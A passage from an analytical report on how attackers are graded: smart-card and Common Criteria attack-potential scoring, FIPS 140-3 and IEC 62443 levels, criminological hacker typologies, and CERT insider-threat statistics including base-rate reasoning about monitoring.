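| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **13** | | **9** |

The sum is 22. On the smart card table, 16 to 20 points mean that the product resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. Anything below 16 gets no rating. The bank card therefore resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, the same result as for the lock. But 22 points on the general table would put the attack in the High band, so a score can be interpreted only if its table is known. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, showed the two tables side by side in a presentation. The EU's version of the smart card rules is ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*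 (2024), last updated in December 2025.

Three weeks of work earn 3 points in the first phase but would earn 6 in the second, probably because a thief who needs three weeks for every card cannot steal much.

Separating the phases also shows why shared secrets are dangerous. If the expert extracts a master key that every card contains, the next attacker has no work left to do, so the Joint Interpretation Library awards no points for exploitation. The score falls from 22 to 13, so the bank card loses its rating.

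An attack can also require too many samples or too much time to be practical. If a maker produces *n* cards, identifying an attack is impractical if it needs at least 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log₁₀ *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, the limit is the lower of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log₁₀ *n*)³). With 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248. Time limits depend on the use. A week is too long to spend extracting a key that the bank will cancel within days, but a year may be worthwhile for a key that works across the whole system.

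### FIPS 140-3 and physical attacks

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold keys and encrypt data. According to Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail*, the payments industry widely uses both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, and the US Defense Department's earlier "Orange Book" strongly influenced both standards.

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. They also cover matters such as how users log in, but the physical requirements are roughly these:

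| Level | Physical protection | Attack it expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None in particular |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering | Someone opens the module, and an inspector notices later |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover | Someone tries to reach the keys by opening or probing the module |
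| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, even without external power, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | A skilled attacker has the module alone, and may drill through it or disturb its operation to cause errors |

The levels specify protective features, and the tester checks that those features are present and work. The tester does not estimate how much time and equipment an attacker would need. A Level 2 seal can be good protection in an office where someone inspects the device, but it won't deter a thief who takes the device home.

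A module receives a separate rating in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of them. Taking the lowest is a valid way to combine ordinal ratings because it requires only their order. It also stops a vendor from offsetting weak key management with a stronger enclosure.

### IEC 62443 puts the attacker back in

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run water treatment plants. It defines its security levels by the kind of violation they should prevent:

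| Security level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

The operator of a plant divides it into zones and chooses a target level for each. The operator can also set levels separately for seven groups of requirements, so a water company might want Level 3 for controlling who can operate the pumps and Level 1 for keeping the pump readings confidential. The standards list the features each level requires. Suppliers can then state which level their products can meet, and the operator can compare the level it has achieved with its target.

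The definitions have the same weaknesses as other scales that combine several attributes. Levels 3 and 4 specify the same means and skills and differ only in resources and motivation, which the definitions don't quantify. A sacked control engineer may have specialist skills and strong motivation but very little money, and so fits none of the levels. The Common Criteria avoids this problem by scoring skill and equipment separately.

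Still, unlike a smart card maker, a plant's operator knows where the system is and who might want to damage it, so defining the level by the attacker makes more sense for a plant than for a product that could end up anywhere. RAND later used standards like these as precedents for grading the protection of AI models.

### When a method becomes public

An attack can take much less effort after a product has been certified. Suppose the expert publishes her method for the hospital lock, with full instructions. A proficient person with the same equipment can now repeat the attack in an afternoon without the restricted manual. On the general table, this scores 0 for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total drops from 18 to 8, so the same unmodified lock now fails even AVA_VAN.1.

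The Joint Interpretation Library deals with part of this problem by letting certification bodies declare an attack "mature". Evaluators then stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. The bank card would lose up to 8 of its 22 points, leaving it without a rating. New products have to meet the tougher test, but cards already in use keep the old design.

In explaining why smart cards needed their own table, CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, noted that an attack can be powerful without being expensive. T-Systems found that most published attacks that reuse a chip's factory test functions were on the border between no rating and the lowest rating.

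### Two laboratories, two scores

Much of the scoring depends on judgement. Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack without repeating it. Even the price of a tool can be ambiguous. The Joint Interpretation Library suggests treating equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised and anything more expensive as bespoke, "whether it is new or refurbished". Suppose the expert's tool costs €230,000 new and €180,000 refurbished. A laboratory that uses the refurbished price scores the bank card at 22, while one that uses the new price adds two points in each phase and scores it at 26, which moves the card up from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate.

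The general method does not work well even on its own worked example. In it, users log in at a terminal with a number of at least four digits, all different. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit possibilities, or 5,026 after the system rejects consecutive sequences such as 3456. An attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking the terminal, so guessing the number takes about 42 hours on average. Common Criteria gives this attack a score of 1 for a layman with "easy access".

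In the points table, however, 42 hours scores 1 and easy access scores another 1, for a total of 2. Easy access also means less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal should count as moderate access, which brings the total to 5. The example describes a score of 1 as below Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in the table. These differences don't change the verdict, because every total up to 9 fails all five levels, but near a boundary they could decide whether a product gets its certificate.

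Smart card evaluators try to limit such disagreements with shared examples and more detailed definitions. The developer can challenge a score before certification, and if the developer and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides. This is sensible, but it lets the developer, who has the most to gain from a high score, argue for one.

### People and supply chains

Attack scores depend on assumptions about people, and the evaluator cannot test those assumptions in a laboratory. In an example from Thiebeauld (2015), an attacker extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. The attack gets 17 points for finding it and 9 for repeating it, for a total of 26, which is Moderate on the current smart card table. Six of those points are for "critical" knowledge of the design. If an employee put the design online, the total would fall to 20 and the rating to Basic.

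The Common Criteria handles this risk separately. Auditors inspect the sites where the developer keeps sensitive information, and smart card rules extend this to subcontractors such as the firm that makes the masks for printing the chip. Secure delivery procedures are supposed to stop anyone from swapping the product on its way to the customer. Soviet agents did almost exactly that with the typewriters in Project GUNMAN. An evaluator could have given an unmodified typewriter an excellent score, but that score would not have covered what might happen to it at customs.

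The part of a product that fails can also be one that the certificate doesn't cover. In 2001 Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton showed how to extract keys from the IBM 4758, a banking device whose hardware had reached the top level of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. They needed about 20 minutes of access with one employee's permissions, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing. The hardware's certificate didn't cover the banking software that ran inside the tamper-resistant casing, and they exploited that software without tampering with the casing.

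### A certified chip that failed

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab described an attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device used to log in to accounts. The flaw was in a cryptographic library that Infineon supplied with the device's security chip. The time taken by one calculation varied slightly with a secret value, and Roche could detect the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

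To copy a key, an attacker has to open the device and measure it for a few minutes with equipment worth roughly €10,000. Roche then needed about a day of computing to recover the secret, though he thought he could shorten this. For many accounts, the attacker also needs the victim's password, and may have to put the device in a new case before returning it to avoid suspicion.

On the smart card table, finding the attack scores roughly 13 points: 5 for more than a month of work, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Repeating it within a day, by a proficient attacker with the same equipment, adds 9. The total of 22 is well short of the 31 points needed for High, the resistance AVA_VAN.5 requires. A certification body might add several points, for instance if it thought the attack required experts in more than one field.

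The evaluators may have scored every attack they knew of correctly. They can only score attacks they find, and the Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, so they may miss a much easier attack. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had replaced Infineon's library in new devices by the time Roche published, but owners of older ones could not update them.

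## Typologies of hackers in criminology and psychology

The Common Criteria does not score attackers' motivation, but criminologists and psychologists study why some people break into computers and whether those people can be grouped into types.

A typology of offenders implies more than a list of labels does. If "old guard hackers" are a real kind of person, their skill, motives and behaviour should tend to go together, and an investigator who knows one should be able to guess the others. The best-known typologies started from somebody's impression of which traits go together.

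### A teenager's five types

Bill Landreth took up hacking at 14 and later received three years' probation for breaking into a commercial email network. Landreth and Rheingold (1985), in *Out of the Inner Circle*, sort hackers into five types:

- Novices, often aged 12 to 14, hack for mischief and soon get bored.
- Students want to learn, and may explore a new system for 20 hours at a stretch.
- Tourists enjoy the puzzle of getting in, look around for a few minutes and leave.
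- Crashers destroy data to impress their peers.
- Thieves want to profit, and often work for the company they steal from.

Landreth's evidence is his own experience and his conversations with other hackers. He considered himself a Student, and his portrait of Students as bright, bored and harmless is flattering. He didn't count Thieves as hackers.

More usefully, the book separates the type of hacker from the effort put into an attack, which it divides into five levels. At the lowest, a hacker spends a few minutes trying obvious account names. At the third, he makes perhaps 40 to 70 educated guesses at a password, and Landreth estimated that 75% to 85% of those who fail at this point give up. The fourth level can involve trying every possible password or visiting the building to read notes left near terminals, and the fifth can involve bribery. Tourists, who mean no harm, are the most likely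 to reach the fourth level, and they may then trade the password to a Crasher.

### Rogers's circle

Other researchers soon made their own lists, and Rogers summarises several of them in *A New Hacker Taxonomy*. From fieldwork in 1996, Chantler classed 30% of hackers as elite, 60% as learners and 10% as "losers and lamers". Parker (1998) described seven profiles, and the most common in his surveys was the "personal problem solver", who turns to crime after more conventional solutions have failed. Rogers, then a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, combined this work into seven types, ordered from least to most skilled.

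*The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy* (Rogers, 2005) arranges eight types of hacker in a circle, or circumplex, because a single scale of skill cannot also show motive. The direction from the centre represents motive, so types with similar motives are neighbours and types with opposed motives are on opposite sides. The distance from the centre represents skill.

| Type | Main motive | Skill |
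|---|---|---|
| Novice | Thrills, ego and acceptance by other hackers | Relies on other people's tools |
| Cyber-punk | Media attention, sometimes money | Writes simple programs |
| Petty thief | Money, sometimes revenge | Learns what the crime requires |
| Internal | Revenge | Often an IT professional |
| Virus writer | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Old guard hacker | Curiosity and intellectual challenge | Deep; writes tools that others use |
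| Professional criminal | Money | High |
| Information warrior | Patriotism | Highest |

Rogers collected no new data for the circle, but drew on his own earlier types and the work of two other researchers. He criticized many existing studies for relying on media reports, doubtful surveys and personal observation, a weakness his own types partly share. He acknowledged this by calling the categories hypothetical and the model a foundation for testing. *Self reported computer criminal behavior* (2006), which he co-wrote, said there were still too few data to test the model's assumptions.

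Between the two papers, Rogers dropped coders, added petty thieves and virus writers, and replaced cyber-terrorists with information warriors. An account in Information Security News therefore overstated the continuity when it said the categories had stayed fairly stable since 1999. Rogers kept an old description of information warriors as "guns for hire" but gave their motive as patriotism, although a gun for hire works for whoever pays. He also defined internals by their access and virus writers by what they produce, so a sacked programmer who leaves a virus on the company's server belongs to both types.

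Skill does not reliably predict harm in this scheme. Rogers's example of a novice is Mafia Boy, a Canadian who flooded websites with traffic in large-scale attacks.

### The Hackers Profiling Project

In 2004, a small, self-funded team began asking hackers about their family, work, friends, targets, motives and ethics. *Profiling Hackers* (Chiesa, 2009) reports about 1,200 questionnaires, including 500 full versions and 573 shorter ones. The team also met many hackers in person and based some of its nine profiles on those meetings.

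| Profile | Age | Motive | What deters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wannabe lamer" | 9–16 | Fashion, boasting | Technical difficulty |
| Script kiddie | 10–18 | Anger, media attention | Technical difficulty; their own first conviction |
| Cracker | 17–30 | Showing power, media attention | Technical difficulty, to some extent |
| Ethical hacker | 15–50 | Curiosity, altruism | Their own first conviction |
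| Quiet, paranoid, skilled hacker | 16–40 | Curiosity, for selfish ends | Nothing on the team's list |
| Cyber-warrior | 18–50 | Profit | Nothing on the team's list |
| Industrial spy | 22–45 | Profit | Nothing on the team's list |
| Government agent | 25–45 | Espionage and counter-espionage | Not rated |
| Military hacker | 25–45 | Monitoring, controlling or crashing systems | Not rated |

A "cyber-warrior" here is a mercenary, whereas Rogers's "information warrior" is a patriot.

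The team rated the deterrent effect of laws as null for all seven profiles that it assessed. This is largely because its questionnaire was for hackers, and so missed people who had considered hacking and decided that it was too risky. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how many people the law deters.

Chiesa told Dark Reading, in *'Profiler' Hacks Global Hacker Culture*, that his team feared attracting only fake hackers, which was one reason it met people face to face. The team planned a stronger check using honeynets, decoy networks that record what intruders do. Comparing the recordings with the questionnaires might have shown whether hackers behave as they claim. This phase had not started by September 2009, so the profiles reached readers before the team could check them against behaviour. UNICRI, the UN crime research institute that collaborated on the project's book, had announced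 its publication for December 2008.

### One offender with several motives

*Out of the Inner Circle* opens with a break-in at a car maker that Landreth calls MegaCar. He reconstructed the dialogue but says the company and the intrusion were real. The hackers printed design memos on the company's printer and announced that some of them wanted to sell the designs, while others thought this would break their unwritten rules. They asked for unlimited accounts and hinted that they would be friendlier in return. One of them boasted to the operators that the hackers were the best. According to Landreth, they never intended to sell anything.

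The hacker who did the boasting is skilled, so he belongs far from the centre of Rogers's circle, but the direction is unclear. His curiosity would put him with the old guard, his wish for recognition with the cyber-punks, and his demand for accounts with the thieves.

Averaging the positions of two motives misplaces a hacker who has both. Suppose, for illustration, that curiosity is at 0° and gain is directly opposite, at 180°. A hacker of skill *r* whom both motives drive equally would be halfway between (*r*, 0) and (−*r*, 0), which is the centre, (0, 0), and the centre represents no skill. Moving him to 90° would preserve his skill but assign him whatever motive is there, which might be one he doesn't have.

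In 2015 Seebruck proposed a "weighted arc" version of the circle to solve this problem. He combined existing typologies with recent case studies, partly because hacktivists and attacks by online crowds fit poorly into the older models. In his version, a type covers an arc instead of a single point, and the weighting shows how much each motive matters. The MegaCar hacker's arc could be weighted heavily at curiosity and more lightly at recognition and gain, all at the same distance from the centre.

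Seebruck also suggested adding diagrams of the social and technical links between groups of hackers. These would help with MegaCar too, because the hacker threatened to post the company's details on bulletin boards where more destructive people might find them, and his own motives would then have been a poor guide to the danger.

The extra flexibility makes the model harder to test. Nobody knows how much of this hacker's motivation was curiosity, so an analyst would have to guess the weights. If he had sold the designs, the analyst could have given gain more weight on the arc and kept the model. Rogers's circle is cruder, but it implies that some motives should rarely occur together, which a survey could disprove.

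### Merging the lists

By 2022, after three decades of work, researchers had many overlapping lists. Chng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Hacker types, motivations and strategies*, reviewed 11 of them and merged them into 13 types and seven motives. They accept that one hacker often has several motives. The types include petty thieves, hacktivists, nation states and students, a category that Landreth had used 37 years earlier. Nation states fit poorly with the others, because a psychologist can ask a student why he hacks but may learn nothing about the people a state employs from its reasons for spying.

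A merged list makes studies easier to compare, but it is less useful as evidence that the types exist, because later researchers often start from earlier lists, as Rogers did. Two lists that both include old guard hackers may therefore rest on the same few observations.

Chng and colleagues also describe the strategies that each type typically uses, so that an investigator can identify the type from the attack. The investigator will sometimes identify the wrong type, because strong attackers use simple methods too. For example, the foreign intelligence service that phished the clerk at the hearing-aid company might easily be mistaken for a petty thief.

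Deriving attacker types from cases avoids copying old categories, but the number of types can still depend on the cases used. Moeckel (2019) derived eight types from more than 200 public documents about crimes against digital banking. In *(De-)Constructing Attacker Categorisations*, Moeckel (2020) extended the study to more than 300 documents and arrived at seven.

### Do the types hold up?

The most direct test comes from *Exploiting the digital frontier*, a study that simplified several taxonomies, including Rogers's, into five types. It surveyed 120 people recruited through websites about hacking and similar activities, and looked for links between each type's characteristic behaviour and a set of motives. The results did not fully support any of its hypotheses about specific behaviours.

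| Type | Motive according to Rogers | Motives in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Old guard hacker | Curiosity and intellectual challenge | Addiction |
| Cyber-punk | Media attention, sometimes money | Money, peer recognition, revenge |
| Internal | Revenge | Money, peer recognition |

Cyber-punks roughly matched Rogers's expectations, but the other two types did not. Behaviours overlapped as well as motives, and the study concluded that a strict taxonomy may not reflect how people behave. The addiction result was also surprising, because Rogers had earlier found no empirical support for claims that hacking is addictive.

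A sample of 120 is too small to settle the question. Five types and seven motives give 35 possible links, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would appear by chance. The failure to find clean types is more convincing than any single link, because people who visit hacking websites are the people the typologies were supposed to describe.

Researchers can use court records to classify hackers without relying on what hackers say about themselves. A team at Danube University Krems randomly sampled 399 of 5,400 records of cybercrime cases in Vienna between 2006 and 2016 and identified three types of offender. Edith Huber, who led the study, nevertheless stressed that no specific group of people commits cybercrime. The three types describe convicted offenders, and it would take another sample to show whether they recur elsewhere.

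Some studies have tested the stereotype of the hacker rather than the typologies. Rogers's summary of early research describes cyber-punks as loners who do badly at school. Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg and her colleagues compared 261 cybercrime suspects with offline offenders. According to SoS-VO's *Inside the Mind of a Cybercriminal*, the cybercrime suspects were more diligent, more conscientious and better at regulating themselves. These are averages, so the suspects could still include several distinct types.

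A much larger online survey, *The Hacker Mentality*, covered 1,385 hackers from 30 countries and found that the more narcissistic ones reported more aggressiveness. The finding concerns degrees of narcissism and doesn't require sorting hackers into types.

Sorting acts may work better than sorting people. Machande, in *Development and testing of a dimensional typology of cyberdeviance*, interviewed 20 people to find the dimensions they use to distinguish kinds of online misconduct. A further 268 people then rated 16 behaviours on five such dimensions, and the ratings produced three groups: acts directed at data, acts directed at other people, and acts that fit neither description well. The scheme still works when one person commits acts from all three groups. However, the groups reflect how participants saw the acts and don't show why anyone commits them.

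### Who is missing from the samples

Court and police samples contain people the authorities caught. Rogers thought that professional criminals tend to escape notice. If he was right, a sample like the one from Vienna will contain mostly less careful offenders, even if researchers draw it at random.

Surveys reach some people the police miss, but only those willing to answer. Rogers noted that early studies often had no proof that a respondent was a hacker, and that online surveys could not stop someone from answering several times. Other studies sampled college students who copied software. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of research on offenders' motives and characteristics, still warned that gaps and the usual research methods may prevent robust conclusions.

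State teams and organised gangs are the hardest to study. Rogers admitted that he knew very little about the make-up of his two most dangerous types, and most of the early research was about cyber-punks. A government hacker may also have a salary, a manager and a list of targets, so researchers could learn from a questionnaire about her curiosity why she applied for the job, but probably not why she broke into a particular ministry.

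Even with a perfect sample, it would be hard to distinguish types of hackers from stages of life. In the Hackers Profiling Project, "wannabe lamers" are aged 9 to 16, script kiddies 10 to 18 and crackers 17 to 30. These could be three kinds of people, or the same people at 12, 15 and 20. Landreth described being a Student as a stage that hackers graduate from. Telling types from stages would require following the same hackers for years.

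### Recruitment, escalation and desistance

The types may be stages that hackers pass through, which would weaken the typologies. But that would also suggest this research can help explain where attackers come from and whether they will still be attacking in five years, which capability scales such as the Defense Science Board's tiers cannot.

Recruitment depends heavily on other hackers. Rogers compares novices who collect trophies to young people who commit a crime to join a gang, and old guard hackers supply these novices with tools. Owen and Head (2023) found that peers, curiosity and a wish for mastery all influence hackers' attitudes towards a hack. Hackers also considered their chance of getting caught, but the severity of the punishment had no significant effect on their intentions. If that holds for beginners, a visit from the police would probably deter more of them than a longer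 maximum sentence.

Some evidence also suggests that offenders escalate in a regular order. Hollinger's 1988 study of university students, as Rogers summarises it, found a progression from pirates, who copied software, to browsers, who looked through other people's files, and then to crackers, who did the most serious damage. He called the pattern Guttman-like, meaning that people who have committed the harder offences have usually committed the easier ones too. This doesn't mean that most pirates will become crackers.

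Criminologists call the end of an offending career "desistance". Sarah Gordon's research, which Rogers cites, found that virus writers usually stop by their middle to late twenties. Chiesa's team thought that script kiddies and ethical hackers stop after their first conviction, while crackers carry on. Many hackers also seem to move into legitimate work, and a capable 17-year-old may well end up defending the kind of system he now breaks into. Landreth estimated that 70% to 80% of the hundreds of system operators he had talked to claimed to have hacked at some point, though they were talking to a hacker and may have exaggerated.

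## Insider threat categories

Insiders already have access to a system, or had it until recently, whereas most of the hackers whom criminologists have studied had to find a way in. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980), the consultant James Anderson looked for ways to detect both kinds of attacker from the usage records kept by a customer's computers.

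He asked whether an attacker had permission to use the computer, and if so, whether he also had permission to use the particular data or program. An attacker without permission to use the computer is an "external" penetrator, even if he is an employee who works in the same building. Among people who are already using the system, Anderson distinguished three classes:

- The masquerader uses someone else's name and password.
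- The legitimate user misuses access of his own. Later versions of the list, such as Hofstra University's *Three Classes of Intruders*, call him the misfeasor.
- The clandestine user has supervisory control of the machine, or can seize it, and so can avoid leaving any record.

The classes are ordered by how hard they are to detect, not by skill. A masquerader's activity is added to the real user's, so it may show up as odd hours or an unusual volume of data. A legitimate user who copies two extra records leaves nothing unusual to find, though he may have no technical ability. Even the clandestine user needs skill only if he has to seize control of the system, and a system administrator already has that control.

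### Access instead of skill

The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004) describes 23 incidents in banking and finance carried out by 26 insiders between 1996 and 2002. In 87% of the cases, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. They typically exploited business rules rather than software flaws. For instance, a loan officer who can both enter and approve a loan can issue one to a fictitious customer without exploiting a software flaw. Only 23% of the insiders held technical positions, according to Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004).

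The Defense Science Board's tiers have no good place for this loan officer. He is less skilled than a Tier I attacker, who at least uses someone else's malicious code, but he can reach accounts that a Tier IV team might spend months trying to get into. Moving him up the scale would credit him with abilities he doesn't have. (RAND's categories for protecting AI models put insiders in the third of five, OC3.)

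### CERT's case database

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has the largest collection of cases in this literature. The collection began in 2001 with a study for the Secret Service, which grew to cover about 150 incidents. It had more than 700 by the time the programme published a book on insider threats in 2012, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) count over 3,000 in the seventh edition of the programme's guide to managing insider risk. In each case, a court convicted the insider or found him liable.

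CERT's original categories were IT sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud and national security espionage. The 2021 guide adds unintentional incidents, misuse of authorised access and workplace violence. The list now mixes two criteria, because unintentional incidents are defined by intent and the other categories by what the insider did. An engineer who wipes a database by mistake does the same damage as a saboteur, but understanding a saboteur's grievances won't help prevent such mistakes.

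The table gives CERT's figures for the three categories it has studied most closely. The sabotage figures come from *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), and the theft figures come from *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011). The fraud column combines the 2004 bank cases with a later study of 67 insider frauds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Accountants are good at fraud* and PR Newswire's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* summarise the later study.

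| | IT sabotage (49 cases) | Theft of intellectual property (48 cases) | Fraud (23 and 67 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | Man (96%) in a technical job (86%), with privileged access from the start (90%) | Man (92%), often in a technical job (56%), still an employee (75%) | Usually not in a technical job; managers and accountants do the most damage |
| Motive | Revenge (84%) | Advantage in a new job or business; 65% already had one | Money, sometimes because of financial problems |
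| Timing | After a bad event at work (92%), usually dismissal or suspension | Within a month of leaving (56%) | More than five years after joining, then 32 months undetected, on average |
| Technique | Remote access (64%), often through accounts the employer doesn't know about | Copying information they had permission to see (almost three-quarters) | Ordinary commands (87%) |

Access replaces technical skill most completely in insider fraud. Saboteurs often have technical ability, but they also know the system and had privileged access to it, so it is hard to say how much their skill contributed. Seniority also seems to help insiders commit fraud. Managers' frauds lasted nearly three years on average, compared with 18 months for other employees, according to Dark Reading's *Watch The Watchers*.

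CERT's category of intellectual property theft overlaps with espionage. In a quarter of the theft cases, the insider gave the information to a foreign company or government organisation. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) compared spies with saboteurs rather than with thieves.

### From an unmet expectation to sabotage

Moore and colleagues took the 30 sabotage cases with the best documentation and looked for a common sequence of events. Suppose that the hearing-aid company's network administrator follows it:

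1. He has a history of ignoring rules, which the researchers call a personal predisposition. Nobody objects when he stores his films on the company's server, so he comes to expect this freedom, and then a little more.
2. A new supervisor enforces the rules and deletes the films. The researchers call this the precipitating event. The administrator now has an unmet expectation and a grievance.
3. He starts arriving late and quarrelling with colleagues. In 97% of the cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour before the attack.
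4. The supervisor reprimands him. This may stop the bad behaviour, or it may make him angrier.
5. He creates a secret account and stops making backups. The account helps him hide what he is doing, which may embolden him to do more. In 87% of the cases, the employer missed technical warning signs like these.
6. The company dismisses him and closes his account, but not the secret one. That night he logs in from home and deletes the designs.

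The model also includes a "trust trap". A company that trusts its staff may monitor them less and therefore notice fewer warning signs. It then concludes that the risk is low, which seems to justify the trust.

The sequence suggests that the company could have intervened at several points, for example by enforcing its rules from the beginning, offering the administrator counselling, or checking for unknown accounts before dismissing him. But the researchers say their case data do not show whether such measures work, and they based the recommendations on expert opinion.

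### Two patterns of theft

According to InformIT, CERT found one pattern in almost every sabotage case but needed two patterns to describe theft. The "Entitled Independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or his own business. The "Ambitious Leader" recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose. In one case, the head of a securities firm's public finance department had his staff collect documents, resigned on behalf of all of them over a weekend, and started work with them at a competitor the next week.

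| | Entitled Independent (27 cases) | Ambitious Leader (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

The differences in planning and deception are useful because they give an employer more chances to notice a group. The evidence for entitlement is weaker. In the 2011 paper, Moore and colleagues hypothesise that Entitled Independents are more likely than Ambitious Leaders to have helped develop what they stole, but their figures show the opposite. They also count having signed an agreement about who owns the information as support for entitlement, but if anything, signing one gives someone less reason to think the information is his.

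The "leader" can be an outsider. In one case, a stranger who falsely claimed to own a competing business befriended a job-hunting employee online, and she sent him more and more confidential material. CERT also put all 12 thefts for foreign beneficiaries in this pattern, counting a wish to help a foreign government or company as implicit recruitment. The category can therefore include someone who acts alone and was never asked to steal anything.

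### Who counts as an insider

Definitions differ on whether the foreign intelligence service became an insider when it logged in with the hearing-aid clerk's password. James P. Anderson called a masquerader, someone who logs in as another user, "an internal user by definition", whoever he was, because the computer cannot distinguish him from the real user. The Hofstra list classifies masqueraders as outsiders. Gardner and colleagues define an insider as an individual who has or had authorised access. Their definition excludes the intelligence service but includes the clerk as an insider who did harm unintentionally.

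Anderson's definition suits the person reading the logs, who sees only that the clerk's account is active at 3 a.m. CERT's definition suits the manager trying to prevent attacks, since treating staff better won't discourage a foreign spy. Both definitions can apply to the same person. In 26% of the 2004 bank cases, the insider used someone else's account, an unattended terminal or social engineering (manipulating people to get access), according to *One quarter of financial fraud incidents*, a summary of the study.

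CERT counts former employees as insiders because of the access they used to have. In its sabotage cases, 59% of the insiders had already left their organisations and 57% had no authorised access when they attacked. Under Anderson's test, those without authorised access would be external penetrators.

CERT also counts contractors and business partners as insiders. A technician from another firm who maintains the hearing-aid company's file server would be an insider, but the company may never hear about his poor performance review or his quarrels at work, so it could miss many of the warning signs in CERT's model. The SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a supplier's trusted software, but they were outsiders because nobody had authorised them to use it.

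North Korean operatives who get remote technology jobs under false identities are harder to classify. Suppose the hearing-aid company hires one as a programmer. He has authorised access from his first day, so he is an insider under CERT's definition, although the company would not have authorised him if it had known who he was. Like a masquerader, he pretends to be someone else, but the account has no other user. Anderson's method is to look for departures from a user's normal pattern, but here the operative's own behaviour sets that pattern.

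CERT's path to sabotage doesn't fit him either, because he was never loyal to the employer and may be a punctual, agreeable colleague. He belongs under both states and insiders on the government lists of actor types. The best time to stop him is during hiring, by checking that the applicant is the person in the documents. That check would not have helped with the network administrator, who used his real identity.

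### Convicted insiders and everyone else

CERT's cases come mainly from the courts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) excludes from its statistics cases that courts dismissed or the parties settled, and most of the rest were in federal criminal courts. The statistics also omit thefts that employers never noticed or handled by quietly firing the thief to avoid publicity. The average of 32 months before detection, for example, covers only frauds that somebody detected. *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013), from the US Department of Homeland Security, reported a lack of detailed and reliable data on insider attacks.

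The studies also lack a comparison group of harmless employees. Moore and colleagues write that personal predispositions explain why some insiders attack while coworkers in the same conditions do not, but they did not study the coworkers. All 30 saboteurs had unmet expectations, but most other employees probably have them too.

The same problem affects their finding that 97% of the saboteurs had experienced a stressful event, such as a bad performance review, a new supervisor or a divorce. If 10% of harmless employees had a similar experience over the same period, such an event would multiply the odds that an employee is a saboteur by 9.7. If 80% did, it would multiply them by only 1.2. CERT's data cannot show which is closer to the truth. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confidently generalise their findings to other cases, and offer them as a way of understanding how attacks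 develop.

Even a sign that really does distinguish thieves from other employees can produce mostly false alarms, because thieves are rare. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom will steal designs this year. A monitoring program flags 80% of thieves and only 2% of everyone else. It flags four thieves and about 200 innocent people, so the probability that a flagged employee is a thief is

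(0.8 × 5) / (0.8 × 5 + 0.02 × 9,995) ≈ 2%.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the program would have to flag only 0.04% of innocent employees, a fiftyfold improvement. Surveys of attacks don't supply the base rate either. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which known or suspected insiders caused 20% of electronic crimes, but that figure doesn't show what share of employees commit them. False alarms can also do harm, because CERT's model implies that treating staff as suspects may create the grievances the company fears.

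The company can do better by running the program only on people who resign. Suppose that 1,000 employees resign during the year and that three of the five thieves are among them, roughly in line with CERT's finding that 56% of thieves steal within a month of leaving. The company can then expect to flag two or three thieves and about 20 other people, so about 11% of the alarms are correct. It will miss the two thieves who stay. Closing every account when someone leaves, including shared and forgotten ones, requires no prediction and would have blocked an obvious route for many of the saboteurs who no longer had permission to log in.

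## What breach data say about attacker tiers

The yearly figures that security companies publish cover outsiders as well as insiders, unlike CERT's collection of court cases. None of these figures records an attacker's tier, but they allow a rough check on three assumptions that tier scales tend to make: strong attackers use simple methods when those are enough, only well-funded teams use zero-days, and damage rises with tier.

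### How Verizon codes a breach

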